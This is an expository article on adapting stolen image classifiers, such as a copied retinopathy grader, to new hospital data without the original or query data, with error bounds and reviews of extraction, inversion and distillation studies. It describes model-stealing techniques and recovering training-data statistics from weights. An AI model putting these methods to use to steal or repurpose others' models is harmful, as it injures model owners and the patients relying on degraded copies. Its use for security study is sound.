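# Adapting a Stolen Model to New Data Without Its Source or Surrogate Data

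## The three data distributions and who has access to them

A machine-learning model usually makes more mistakes when its inputs begin to differ from the data it was trained on. *Domain adaptation* is the family of techniques for repairing such a model, and most of them need the original training data as well as the new data. Someone who has stolen a model seldom has the original data, and an owner may have deleted it. Either can still use *source-free adaptation*, which adjusts the trained model using only new inputs, usually unlabelled ones. How well that can work depends on which data shaped the model, and this is not as obvious as it may seem for a stolen model.

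Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and doctors grade it in five steps from photographs of the back of the eye. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) trained a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes) on about 34,000 such photographs. They then used it as a stranger would use an online service that charges per query, sending images and receiving class probabilities. The images were 60,000 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs with no category for eye disease, and they trained a second network to reproduce the answers. On held-out retinal photographs, the original was right 58.1% of the time and the copy 47.7%, where guessing would score 20%. A copy trained using Flickr photographs instead scored 47.0%. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated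 the experiment with 100,000 ImageNet pictures and a more accurate original, which scored 71.1%; the copy scored 53.5%.

Neither study tested a stolen copy in a hospital with different cameras and patients. In *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary grader, not a copy, on one public collection and tested it on 1,744 images from another. It flagged 92.7% of the eyes that needed a specialist in the first collection, but 35.0% in the second. It raised few false alarms on either, so its failure was almost entirely in passing diseased eyes as healthy. Other graders have also done badly on outside data. The one in *Diffusion-augmented contrastive learning for diabetic retinopathy severity classification* lost 16.7 points of accuracy on a separately collected dataset. In *How well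 do frozen foundation models transfer?*, a classifier built on RETFound, a large pretrained retinal model, detected none of 270 mild cases from an outside collection.

Three datasets are involved, each with its own *distribution*, meaning the kinds of input it contains and how common each kind is. The victim data, P_V, are the retinal photographs used to train the *victim model*, the original that someone steals. The surrogate data, P_Q (Orekondy and colleagues write P_A), are the web photographs that the thief sent to the victim model as queries. The target data, P_T, are the new hospital's scans, which normally come without labels because labelling them would take a specialist's time. The copy learned from P_Q to imitate a model trained on P_V, but it has to work on P_T.

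### Stolen weights and trained copies

Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, distinguish between replicating a model or its parts exactly and imitating its behaviour. A network's behaviour depends on its *weights* or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a thief who gets the file of weights has the victim model itself. The thief can get that file through a break-in or a disloyal employee, or recover at least part of it from the hardware. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, mention attacks that recover a model's exact properties from electromagnetic emissions, power use or timing. By contrast, a copy trained on answers to queries has its own parameters and often a different architecture.

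For very simple models, queries alone can reveal the exact weights. Logistic regression turns d input numbers x into a probability 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+β)), with d unknown weights w and one unknown constant β. Each returned probability gives one linear equation in those unknowns, so d + 1 random queries will normally determine the whole model, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). The thief then holds the victim's own weights, regardless of which queries were used. With large networks, a thief who can only send queries normally settles for imitating the model, and the imitation depends heavily on the choice of queries.

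This is why "source data" changes its meaning from one theft to the other. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Source-free Domain Adaptation*, define the task in two stages: someone trains a model on labelled source data, and later someone adapts it to unlabelled target data with the source gone. The source is whatever the model learned from in the first stage. For stolen weights that is P_V. For a copy it is P_Q, and the labels were the victim's outputs, not a doctor's diagnoses. A method that tries to recover "the source data" from the copied retina classifier is therefore looking for web photographs. (There is a further complication. In the Knockoff Nets experiments both victim and copy started from a network that someone had already trained on ImageNet, so both carry traces of a collection that belongs to neither party.)

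Security and adaptation papers use "target" differently. In security it often refers to the victim. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, define the "target model" as the original under attack. In adaptation the "target domain" is the new data, and Kim, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation without Source Data*, call the network they are adapting the "target model". The meaning of "surrogate" also varies. Atli and colleagues use it for the copy. In *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, surrogate data are stand-in queries, while Fang, Yap and colleagues (2023), in *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use "surrogate source data" for samples selected from the target data to imitate a missing source. Below, "victim" always means the original model that was stolen, "target" means the new data, and "surrogate data"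 means the queries.

### What each holder still has

Four people might want to adapt the same retina classifier to the new hospital. All four have the hospital's unlabelled scans but share little else.

| Holder | Data besides P_T | Parameters | Queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who deleted the training data | None; P_V is gone | The victim's, in full | Unlimited, on the owner's machine |
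| Thief with stolen weights | None; never had P_V | The victim's, in full | Unlimited, on the stolen file |
| Thief with a copy | P_Q and the victim's answers, if kept; never had P_V | The copy's only | While the service stays open and the money lasts |
| Later holder of that copy | None | The copy's only | None, unless the holder can identify the service and pay for it |

A thief with the stolen weights is in the same technical position as the owner, though their legal positions are very different. Results from ordinary source-free adaptation apply directly to stolen weights because the model is the same. They apply to a copy only by analogy. However, the thief with a copy can query the victim model, which the later holder cannot do. The thief could send it the hospital's scans and learn from its outputs, which is close to what Fang and colleagues call black-box adaptation.

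Fang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues give similar reasons why the owner's P_V is unavailable: privacy rules, confidentiality, copyright, and the cost of storing, moving and processing large datasets.

Because the thief chose the queries, it is less obvious how they could lose access to P_Q. If the queries came from ImageNet, the loss is mild, since anyone can download ImageNet again and draw a fresh sample from the same distribution. Only the victim's answers are gone, and the copy's own outputs approximate those. Generated queries are harder to recover. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes two attacks, MAZE and DFME, that train a generator to produce the inputs and need millions of queries where Knockoff Nets needs thousands. Some attacks of this type search for inputs on which the copy and the victim disagree most, so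 the generator keeps changing as the copy improves. A thief who saved only the finished copy, or even the copy and the final generator, could not reproduce the queries from the early rounds.

Shen and colleagues copied a model that writes reports on chest X-rays, starting from CIFAR-100, a public set of small everyday pictures. The victim's reports on the unaltered pictures were repetitive and mentioned little disease. So in each round, the attack took a varied report written by a separate language model, computed a slight change to each picture that would push the current copy's output towards that report, and sent the altered picture to the victim. Someone who later downloads CIFAR-100 has the original pictures but not the queries, because every alteration depended on an unfinished version of the copy.

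Finally, the thief can pass the copy to someone else without the data used to train it. Extraction papers generally don't cover what happens to a copy after it leaves the thief, so the last row of the table rests on reasoning, not documented cases. Such a transfer is easy to imagine, though, because a file of weights is small and useful by itself, unlike millions of synthetic images.

### Inside a classifier, and two ways to score a copy

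Most adaptation methods treat a classifier as two parts. The *feature extractor* turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, that summarise what matters for the task. A final layer (also called the classifier, confusingly) turns the features into one score z_k for each class k. The *softmax* function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

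People read this softmax output as the model's probabilities for the classes, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. Some services return all the probabilities, while stricter ones return only the predicted label.

*Entropy* measures how spread out those probabilities are: H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k. If the retina classifier gives each of the five grades a probability of 0.2, the entropy is log 5, the maximum. If it gives one grade 0.9 and the others 0.025 each, the entropy is about 29% of that maximum. Entropy can be computed without labels, so it is useful to someone who has none. For a model moved from artistic pictures to clip art, Kim and colleagues found that low-entropy predictions were right more often than the rest. However, predictions with entropy below a fifth of the maximum made up only about 30% of the samples, and even a low-entropy prediction can be wrong.

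Two scores describe how good a copy is. *Accuracy* is the share of test inputs on which its answer matches the true label. *Fidelity* is the share on which its answer matches the victim's, right or wrong. In the notation of Oliynyk and colleagues, with victim f, copy f̂ and N test inputs x_i with true labels y_i:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i 1[f̂(x_i) = y_i]

fidelity = (1/N) Σ_i 1[f̂(x_i) = f(x_i)]

where 1[·] is one if the statement in brackets holds and zero otherwise. A copy that reproduces one of the victim's mistakes gains fidelity and no accuracy; a copy that happens to correct the mistake does the reverse.

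Accuracy and fidelity, the rate at which a copy agrees with the original, can rank copies differently. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) copied a gallbladder cancer classifier that was 90.16% accurate, using 5,000 ultrasound frames and only the label it predicted for each. One copy reached 72.95% accuracy and 80.33% fidelity. Another, with a different architecture, scored 77.05% on both, so it was more accurate but agreed with the original less often. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/122, which suggests that there were 122 test images and that the copies differed by five correct answers and four agreements. These differences are too small to justify choosing one architecture over the other, but they show that neither score can substitute for the other.

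Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues distinguished disagreement averaged over test inputs that resemble the victim's training data from disagreement averaged over inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, but neither distribution is P_T. The *target disagreement* is the share of target inputs on which copy and victim differ, which equals one minus the fidelity on P_T. Estimating it requires queries to the victim, and estimating accuracy on P_T requires labels. The later holder of a copy has neither queries nor labels, so they cannot estimate either number for the hospital where the copy is in use.

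### How one distribution can differ from another

X denotes the input and Y its true label. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the correct label for a given input, P(Y|X), does not, as when a new scanner renders the same retinas darker. Under *label shift*, the class frequencies, P(Y), change but the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), does not, as when retinopathy is more common in one region than in another. Under *concept shift*, P(Y|X) itself changes. *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives the example of health centres that use different grading scales, so the same image gets different labels at different centres. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) adds *conditional shift*, usually understood as a change in P(X|Y), as when a disease comes to look different.

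Definitions of shift vary between papers and sometimes contain mistakes. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines label shift with P(Y|X) held fixed. But if P(Y) changes and P(Y|X) does not, then P(X) must have changed, which makes label shift a special case of covariate shift, although the paper aims to distinguish the two. The usual definition avoids this problem by holding P(X|Y) fixed.

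The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Lightly rescaling a model's outputs can often correct label shift, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that it may make matters much worse when the real cause is covariate shift. Unlabelled data cannot help with concept shift, because the images look the same whichever scale the doctors use. The retinopathy example may contain some of each kind of shift. Boumeshed and colleagues note that their two collections followed different grading protocols, and that their design cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of differences between the images. Agreement with the experts, on a standard score where 1 is perfect, had fallen from 0.873 to 0.455. Moving the cut-off points between grades, with the help of target labels, raised it only to 0.583.

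Covariate shift assumes that the correct label for an input is the same before and after the shift. But a copy can be trained on inputs that have no correct label, such as a photograph of a dog sent to a model that grades retinopathy. The only labels on P_Q are the victim's outputs, which introduce a second source of error.

### Two lines of research

Work on model extraction has roots in learning theory. Tramèr and colleagues extended a method for simple linear classifiers that they credit to Lowd and Meek, and in 2016 they applied model extraction to commercial services. They copied models hosted by Amazon and BigML with between 650 and 4,013 queries, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested, though they had trained the originals in their own accounts. When Orekondy and colleagues tried this approach on large image classifiers in 2019, the results were no better than chance,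 which is partly why the success of random web photographs was surprising. Oliynyk and colleagues have since counted 97 papers that introduce methods for stealing a model's behaviour, almost half of them aimed at image classifiers.

Source-free adaptation began as a response to privacy concerns, because an organisation may be unable to share source data such as faces and fingerprints even when it can share a model trained on them. Kim and colleagues described their 2020 method as the first, to their knowledge, to adapt a model without any source data. SHOT, which later work builds on heavily, dates from the same year. On Office-31, a benchmark of 31 categories of images from three settings, Kim and colleagues' method raised average accuracy from 82.2% to 87.2%, slightly above the best method they compared that used source data. On the larger Office-Home benchmark, it reached 65.7%, against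 68.5% for the best method that used source data. By 2023, Yu and colleagues had compared more than 30 methods.

Extraction and adaptation experiments seldom overlap. Extraction researchers usually test a copy on the victim's task, with inputs that resemble P_V. Adaptation researchers usually start with a model trained on correct labels from a related domain. Neither setup covers a copy made with web photographs and moved to a new hospital, and most of the evidence about how to repair such a copy comes from models that were not made by extraction.

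## How copying adds a second source of error

When a copy of the retina classifier misgrades a scan at the new hospital, either the victim would have misgraded it too or the copy gives a different answer from the victim. If the victim is right and the copy agrees with it, the copy is also right. So the copy's error rate on the target data is at most the victim's error rate on that data plus the target disagreement.

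Let f be the victim, f̂ the copy and y the true label, with inputs x drawn from P_T:

e_T(f) = P[f(x) ≠ y], the victim's error

e_T(f̂) = P[f̂(x) ≠ y], the copy's error

D_T = P[f̂(x) ≠ f(x)], the target disagreement.

Whenever the copy is wrong, either the victim is wrong or the two models differ, so

e_T(f̂) ≤ e_T(f) + D_T.

On the same data, the copy's error rate is at most the victim's error rate plus the rate at which the two models disagree. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, call this the triangle inequality for classification error, because disagreement rates behave like distances.

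The same reasoning gives a lower limit. Whenever the victim is wrong, either the copy is wrong or the two differ, so e_T(f) ≤ e_T(f̂) + D_T. And whenever the two differ, at least one of them is wrong, because each input has only one correct label, so D_T ≤ e_T(f) + e_T(f̂). Solving both for the copy's error and keeping the larger result gives the full range:

|e_T(f) − D_T| ≤ e_T(f̂) ≤ e_T(f) + D_T.

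If the victim misgrades 20 of every 100 scans at the new hospital and the copy disagrees with it on 15, the copy's error is between 5% and 35%. It reaches 35% if the victim graded all 15 of those scans correctly, since the copy then adds 15 mistakes to the victim's 20. It falls to 5% if all 15 are among the victim's mistakes and the copy grades them correctly. With five grades, the two models can also give different wrong grades to the same scan, which neither adds to nor reduces the number of mistakes.

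The width of the range is twice the smaller of the two numbers, so nearly every disagreement with a very accurate victim is a new mistake. When the victim is weak, we can tell little from disagreement alone about whether the copy is better or worse.

A copy can be more accurate than its victim in practice. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) trained 180 copies of each of three victims that sort the small pictures of CIFAR-10, a public collection, into ten classes. One victim was wrong on 6.39% of the test pictures, and one of its copies disagreed with it on 6.50%. Given those two figures, the copy's error could have been anywhere from 0.11% to 12.89%, and it was 3.33%. The copy was right and the victim wrong on 4.52% of the test pictures, and the reverse was true on 1.46%. The copy probably did better because it started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while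 the victim started from scratch.

Oliynyk and colleagues also found that copies reproduce a victim's correct answers far better than its mistakes. They trained a copy of each victim, using the same architecture and 45,000 queries from CIFAR-10 itself. These copies repeated 95% to 98% of the correct answers, but only 21% to 51% of the mistakes. Fidelity therefore rose with the victim's accuracy, from 90.61% for a victim that was 91.76% accurate to 93.50% for one at 93.61% and 96.84% for one at 97.14%. They describe the victim's accuracy as a limit on fidelity, but the relationship is better treated as a strong tendency, because a copy could in principle learn the mistakes too, and one of their copies reached 91.95% fidelity to the victim that was 91.76% accurate.

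If the tendency also holds on shifted data, which they did not test, the two terms of the bound rise together. When the victim makes more mistakes at the new hospital, there are more mistakes that the copy can fail to reproduce, so the two models disagree more often. But these extra disagreements are on scans the victim already gets wrong, so they cannot add to the copy's error. The upper limit would then be too pessimistic, because it counts every disagreement as a new mistake.

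### From the queries to the new data

A thief who keeps some queries out of training can use them to measure D_Q, the rate at which the copy and the victim disagree on fresh inputs from P_Q. A lemma by Ben-David and colleagues, which applies to any two models, bounds how far D_T can differ from D_Q.

Take a family of models H that contains both the victim and the copy. Any two models in H disagree at some rate on P_Q and at some rate on P_T. The *HΔH divergence* is twice the largest gap between those rates that any pair in H can produce:

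d_HΔH(P_Q, P_T) = 2 max |P_Q[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − P_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|, over all h, h′ in H.

The victim and the copy are one such pair, so their own gap cannot exceed half the divergence:

D_T ≤ D_Q + ½ d_HΔH(P_Q, P_T).

Putting this into the first bound gives

e_T(f̂) ≤ e_T(f) + D_Q + ½ d_HΔH(P_Q, P_T).

If the copy disagreed with the victim on 5% of the held-back queries, and half the divergence were 10 percentage points, they would disagree on at most 15% of the hospital's inputs, as in the example. Ben-David and colleagues wrote about two-class problems and ordinary domain adaptation, but the step from D_Q to D_T works for any number of classes if the divergence counts disagreements in this way, and it needs no true labels. The victim is a fixed rule that answers every input, even a dog photograph, so the copy's task of imitating it is the same under P_Q and P_T.

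Oliynyk and colleagues copied their most accurate victim using 45,000 images from an image generator. The copy agreed with the victim on 97.50% of held-out generated images, but on only 74.00% of real CIFAR-10 test images. Disagreement rose by 23.5 points, from 2.5% to 26%, so half the divergence between the generated and real images must be at least that large for any H that contains both models. When the queries came from CINIC-10, a harder dataset with the same ten classes, agreement instead rose from 83.48% on held-out CINIC-10 images to 91.76% on CIFAR-10. The bound covers the worst case, and moving to easier data can reduce disagreement. Both experiments used the victim's own kind of data as the new data, so they isolate the effect of the queries but don't include a third distribution.

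*DeepTracer* (2025), a paper on watermarking models, similarly compares the accuracy of copies made from one CIFAR-10 victim with different sets of queries. Queries from CIFAR-10 itself produced a copy whose accuracy was 2.22% below the victim's. The shortfall was 4.34% with TinyImageNet, 5.62% with CIFAR-100 and 9.88% with NICO, which are also collections of photographs. Fashion-MNIST, whose small grey pictures of clothes are very different from CIFAR-10's photographs, produced a copy that was right only 31.88% of the time.

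The victim's outputs may also be poor training data for the copy when the queries are unlike the data the victim was trained on. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Model Extraction Attacks in GAN-Based Image Translation via Domain Shift Mitigation*, studied models that redraw images, for example by turning horses into zebras. Given an unfamiliar picture, such a victim may return a flawed zebra, and the copy then learns from it. They got better copies by penalising differences in fine detail and by steering training towards solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights. The thief has to apply both methods while training the copy, so someone who receives the finished copy can't use them.

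### Why the bound is hard to use

The divergence term would probably make the bound useless for the retina classifier. Almost any modern network can tell a web photograph from a retinal scan. If H includes two models that agree on every web photograph and disagree on every scan, half the divergence is 100 points, and the bound allows the copy to be wrong on every scan. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) describes bounds of this kind as usually vacuous in practice. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) notes that the exact divergence is also intractable to compute, because the maximum runs over every pair of models in H.

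Someone who has only the copy cannot measure the victim's error on the new scans, and can know D_Q only if the thief recorded it and passed it on. Estimating the divergence requires only unlabeled samples from both distributions, so the holder could try if the queries came from a known public collection, but probably not if the thief generated them. A thief who can still query the victim doesn't need the divergence, because sending the victim a few hundred hospital scans gives a direct estimate of D_T.

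Rosenfeld and Garg propose a less pessimistic calculation. They keep one model fixed and search for a *critic*, a second model that agrees with the first on the old data and disagrees with it as much as possible on the new data. They limit the search to simple critics built on the fixed model's features, and assume that the true labelling rule disagrees with the model no more than the worst critic does. In their tests on image benchmarks, the resulting error bound almost always held, and it stayed informative when accuracy dropped by as much as 70%.

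For a copy, the calculation could give a limit on D_T if the victim replaced the true labelling rule. Their experiments did not include copied models, and the assumption is less safe for these because the victim may rely on features that the copy never learned. The search also needs inputs from P_Q and a value for D_Q, and it must find a critic that is bad enough, or the limit will be too low and falsely reassuring. Marchant and colleagues proved that the training objectives in earlier work, including Rosenfeld and Garg's, can lead to the wrong critic even with unlimited data. Their replacement found a larger disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios they tried.

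### Matching the answers does not fix the model

The divergence has to cover so many pairs of models because a set of answers rarely determines a single model. Suppose the victim flags a scan when its lesion score exceeds 0.6, and every query scored below 0.3 or above 0.8. A copy with any cut-off between 0.3 and 0.8 reproduces all the answers. If its cut-off is 0.4, it will flag target scans that score between 0.4 and 0.6, which the victim would pass. More training on the same queries cannot correct this, because the copy already matches the victim on all of them. Logistic regression avoids this problem when the victim returns probabilities, but a large network has millions of weights, and many settings of them fit the same answers.

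Training can fail to reproduce the original model's behavior even on familiar inputs. In *knowledge distillation*, a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher, and the teacher's owner usually controls both. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that students' predictions differed considerably from their teachers', although the students had the capacity to match them exactly. Adding generated images to the training set made students match their teachers more closely (higher fidelity) but lowered test accuracy. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), even students with the same design as their teachers always had fidelity below 100% on test data.

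Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied how much copies of similar quality can differ. They used 60% of each dataset to train a victim model, 20% for queries and 20% for testing, and made one copy per dataset with each of two attacks. One attack was Knockoff Nets, with queries taken from the 20% query split instead of web photographs. They then made thousands of variants of each copy using *dropout*, which switches off a random share of a network's units. For the tables of census data, they sampled 5,000 variants at each of ten dropout rates, from 1% to 10%. These variants stand in for a *Rashomon set*, the collection of all models that perform almost equally well on the same task.

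The census tasks were to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 (ACSIncome), had stayed in the same home for a year (ACSMobility) or had a job (ACSEmploy). Under Knockoff Nets, fidelity to the victim stayed above 0.91 on all three. Under the other attack, it was mostly above 0.85 on ACSIncome and above 0.94 on the other two. Baltz and colleagues then compared the variants with the copy they came from. *Ambiguity*, the share of people for whom at least one variant differs from the copy, ranged from 20% to 100%. *Discrepancy*, the largest share of people for whom any single variant differs from the copy, was 8% to 10% on ACSIncome, 4% to 5% on ACSEmploy and close to zero on ACSMobility at dropout rates up to 3%.

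Ambiguity can be high even when every variant is nearly identical to the copy. If each of 5,000 variants changed a random 0.1% of the answers, more than 99% of people would get a changed answer from at least one of them. Something like this probably happened with ACSMobility, where ambiguity reached 100% with almost no discrepancy. Discrepancy is more useful to a person who holds a single copy. On ACSIncome, it means that a slightly different version of the copy, with similar average fidelity, would have changed the prediction for up to one person in ten.

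Results on medical images were similar. When the task was to classify small chest X-rays as pneumonia or healthy, fidelity was about 0.96 with both attacks. Ambiguity rose from about 30% to more than 70% as dropout increased, but discrepancy stayed below 4.4%.

These results do not measure target disagreement. The variants come from applying dropout to one copy, so they only cover models close to it, and a copy retrained from a different starting point might differ more. Baltz and colleagues make a similar point when they call their estimates conservative. Discrepancy compares a variant with the copy, not with the victim. The test data also came from the same distribution as the queries, so the study does not cover a move to a new domain. It does show that the choice between similar copies matters even when the queries are as informative as they could be. If the queries had little in common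 with the new data, they would do less to make the copies agree on it.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) includes a theorem that models which perform well on one distribution stay close to the best available after a slight covariate shift. But the theorem concerns overall performance, and two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. It also covers only slight shifts. Switching to a slightly different camera may be one, but moving from web photographs to retinal scans is not.

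### The network the copy starts from

If the queries do not determine how a copy behaves on some inputs, the network it started from may. Thieves usually start with a pretrained network, or *backbone*, and adjust it. *StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the thief and victim start with different backbones. The victim models used LoRA, which leaves the backbone's weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones.

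In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the copy on the victim's own training images, so P_Q and P_V were the same, but gave it a different backbone. They then compared the two models' predictions. For victims that recognised 200 species of bird or 67 kinds of room, the predictions were closer on held-out images from the same task than on images from CC3M, a large collection of captioned web pictures. They attribute the difference to the backbones. Training had made the two networks give similar answers on bird photographs, but on other pictures each network's predictions still partly reflected its own pretraining.

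The result fits the theory, though their measure probably exaggerates the effect. They used cross-entropy, which equals the entropy of the victim's prediction plus a term for how far the copy's prediction departs from it. A bird classifier is likely to be unsure about a picture of a kitchen, and that uncertainty raises the cross-entropy even for a perfect copy. They also plotted the distributions without reporting how often the predicted labels differed, so the experiment gives no value for D_T.

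The effect of the backbone on ordinary test accuracy is easier to interpret. In this comparison, the thief had 10,000 queries and used generated images. The victims' backbone was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and the thief had either the same network or one pretrained without labels on the smaller ImageNet-1k.

| Task | Victim | Copy, same backbone | Copy, different backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUBS200) | 88.09% | 73.23% | 50.14% |
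| Objects (Caltech256) | 94.47% | 89.30% | 65.01% |
| Rooms (Indoor67) | 85.52% | 82.61% | 65.07% |
| Food (Food101) | 91.07% | 80.57% | 44.53% |
| Flowers (Flowers102) | 98.66% | 87.46% | 61.16% |

Using a different backbone lowered results by 17.5 to 36 points. The drop was larger for Knockoff Nets, which fell from 70.95% to 6.77% on birds. The abstract of *StolenLoRA* reports a success rate (the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's) of up to 96.60%, "even in cross-backbone scenarios", but that figure comes from a copy with the same backbone as the victim. The best result with a different backbone was 76.09%.

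Some of the loss may not come from a mismatch. The second backbone was trained on a smaller collection and without labels, so it may have been a worse starting point for recognising birds and food. A test with two equally good backbones would separate the two explanations. The numbers also come from the victim's own tasks, so they do not measure how well the copies would perform after a further shift. Still, a copy's history clearly includes more than its queries. Oliynyk and colleagues' review of attacks on image classifiers lists pretrained models as a part of the attacker's knowledge that earlier work had overlooked.

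### Stolen weights start with no disagreement

A thief who takes the file of weights avoids all of this. D_T is zero, and the range shrinks to a single value, the victim's own error on the target data. Ben-David and colleagues bound that error as follows, leaving aside an allowance for finite samples:

e_T(f) ≤ e_V(f) + ½ d_HΔH(P_V, P_T) + λ.

Here e_V(f) is the victim's error on its own kind of data, and λ is the smallest total error that any one model in H can achieve on P_V and P_T. If the new hospital grades retinopathy on a different scale, no single model can match both sets of labels, so λ is large. The disagreement term for a copy needed no λ because the victim's answers served as the labels on both sides.

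A copy therefore faces two shifts, which can differ in size. It inherits the victim's shift from P_V to P_T, and its imitation of the victim adds a shift from P_Q to P_T. If the new hospital has the same cameras and patients as the clinics that supplied the victim's training data, the first shift is negligible and the stolen weights should work without adaptation. A copy made with web photographs may still do badly there, because it was never trained on retinal scans.

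Stolen weights and an imitation copy still differ once adaptation begins. A model must disagree with the victim to correct the victim's mistakes, so a rise in D_T can be a good sign. With stolen weights, adaptation introduces every disagreement, and the holder can find each one by running the original file alongside the adapted one. An adapted copy also has disagreements left over from the imitation. Its holder can compare it with the unadapted copy to see what adaptation changed, but without the victim cannot tell which of the unchanged answers are imitation errors.

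## Reconstructing or replacing the missing data

Ordinary domain adaptation trains a model to classify labelled source data correctly while making the features of the target data resemble those of the source data. If this works, the final layer can handle a scan from the new hospital as it would a familiar one. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *VDM-DA*, write the training objective as

L = L_cls(source features, source labels) + L_div(source features, target features),

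where L_cls penalises wrong answers and L_div measures the gap between the two sets of features. Both terms need source data. Someone who has none can look for a stand-in, such as images recovered from the model, the output of a generator, or a selection of public photographs. The model labels the stand-in, and ordinary adaptation can then go ahead.

A stand-in does not always have to look like the lost data. *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *data impressions* for synthetic samples that resemble the original training data, and *alternative data* for any synthetic samples that can replace the original data in distillation. A student can learn from very strange images if the teacher's outputs on them are informative. Adaptation places stricter demands on the stand-in, because L_div pulls the target features towards the stand-in's features, wherever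 those lie.

### Recovering images from the weights

*Model inversion* uses a trained model to construct inputs that fit it. For many image networks, the most useful clue is in the *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale the network's internal features using their mean and variance over each batch of training images. These layers also store running averages of the means and variances alongside the weights, for use after training. Anyone who has the model file therefore has a rough statistical summary of the training images.

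Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used this summary in a method called DeepInversion. It starts with a batch of random noise x̂, picks a class y for each image, and adjusts the pixels step by step to minimise

L(x̂, y) + R_prior(x̂) + α Σ_l ( ‖μ_l(x̂) − m_l‖ + ‖σ²_l(x̂) − v_l‖ ).

The first term is small when the network assigns the images to the chosen classes, and the second penalizes unnatural pixel noise. In the sum, μ_l and σ²_l are the mean and variance of the batch's features at layer l, m_l and v_l are the stored averages, and α is the weight given to the match. Computing the adjustments requires the network's weights, so the method works on a stolen file or a copy, but not on a model behind an online service.

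Yin and colleagues tested the images by using them to train a new network to imitate the original, which was 95.42% accurate on CIFAR-10. With images made using the class term alone, the new network reached 13.61%, little better than guessing. Adding R_prior raised this to 29.98%, and then adding the batch statistics raised it to 91.43%. A further term that favoured images on which the two networks disagreed raised it to 93.26%.

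The results on ImageNet were weaker. Training on 140,000 recovered images gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 77.26% for the original model, although a longer training run reached 73.8%. With the shorter run, 127,000 real photographs from a different collection, MS COCO, did better than the recovered images, giving 72.3%. The photographs also took much less computation to obtain, since generating 215,000 images took 2,800 GPU hours, or 260 with a faster variant.

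The recovered images also tended to have simplified backgrounds, such as plain green for grass. Yin and colleagues suggest that a trained network keeps mainly the details it needs to tell the classes apart. The method may be sensitive to its settings. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran it on TinyImageNet in *Distribution Shift Matters for Knowledge Distillation with Webly Collected Images*, and the new network was only 6.98% accurate, compared with 66.44% for the original.

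These experiments all inverted ordinary models. A copy's stored averages describe the queries, P_Q, so inverting the copied retina classifier should produce something like web photographs. The class term would select pictures that the copy classifies as grade 3, which might not contain a retina or any sign of disease. It would also reproduce the copy's boundaries between grades, including any that differ from the victim's.

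Even as a record of P_Q, the averages are incomplete. Very different sets of images can have the same means and variances. Running averages also give the most weight to recent batches, so if the thief used a generator that kept changing, they mostly describe its last rounds. Some networks store no such averages. Vision transformers, the type of network that Wang and colleagues copied in *StolenLoRA*, normally use normalisation that computes its statistics afresh for each input.

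Stolen weights are a better starting point because their averages come from P_V and their classes from doctors' labels. Inversion might then produce recognisable images of retinas. It is less certain to reproduce the small lesions that separate one grade from the next, because the ImageNet pictures lost so much detail.

### Generating source-like data

The holder can train a *generator*, a network that turns random numbers into images, instead of optimising each image separately. The student learns from images on which it disagrees with the teacher, as in the extraction attacks that use generators. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) describes a further penalty, based on the batch statistics, that keeps the images close to the teacher's training data. Yu and colleagues describe source-free adaptation methods that use the same penalty to generate a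 virtual source domain.

Generators can fail for no obvious reason. In *Teacher as a Lenient Expert* (2024), two accurate digit classifiers had been trained the same way, but one method for distilling a student from each failed completely on the second. The student gave the same answer for every digit and stayed at 10% accuracy. Someone with only one stolen model cannot switch to another if the method fails on it.

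Tian and colleagues generate features instead of images. The final layer of a classifier has one list of weights for each class, which they treat as a template for that class's typical features. They create virtual features by rescaling a template and adding random noise. The distance between the two most similar templates determines the amount of noise. They then train a second network, a *discriminator*, to distinguish virtual features from target features, while the feature extractor learns to make them indistinguishable. Target images with uncertain predictions count for more in this step.

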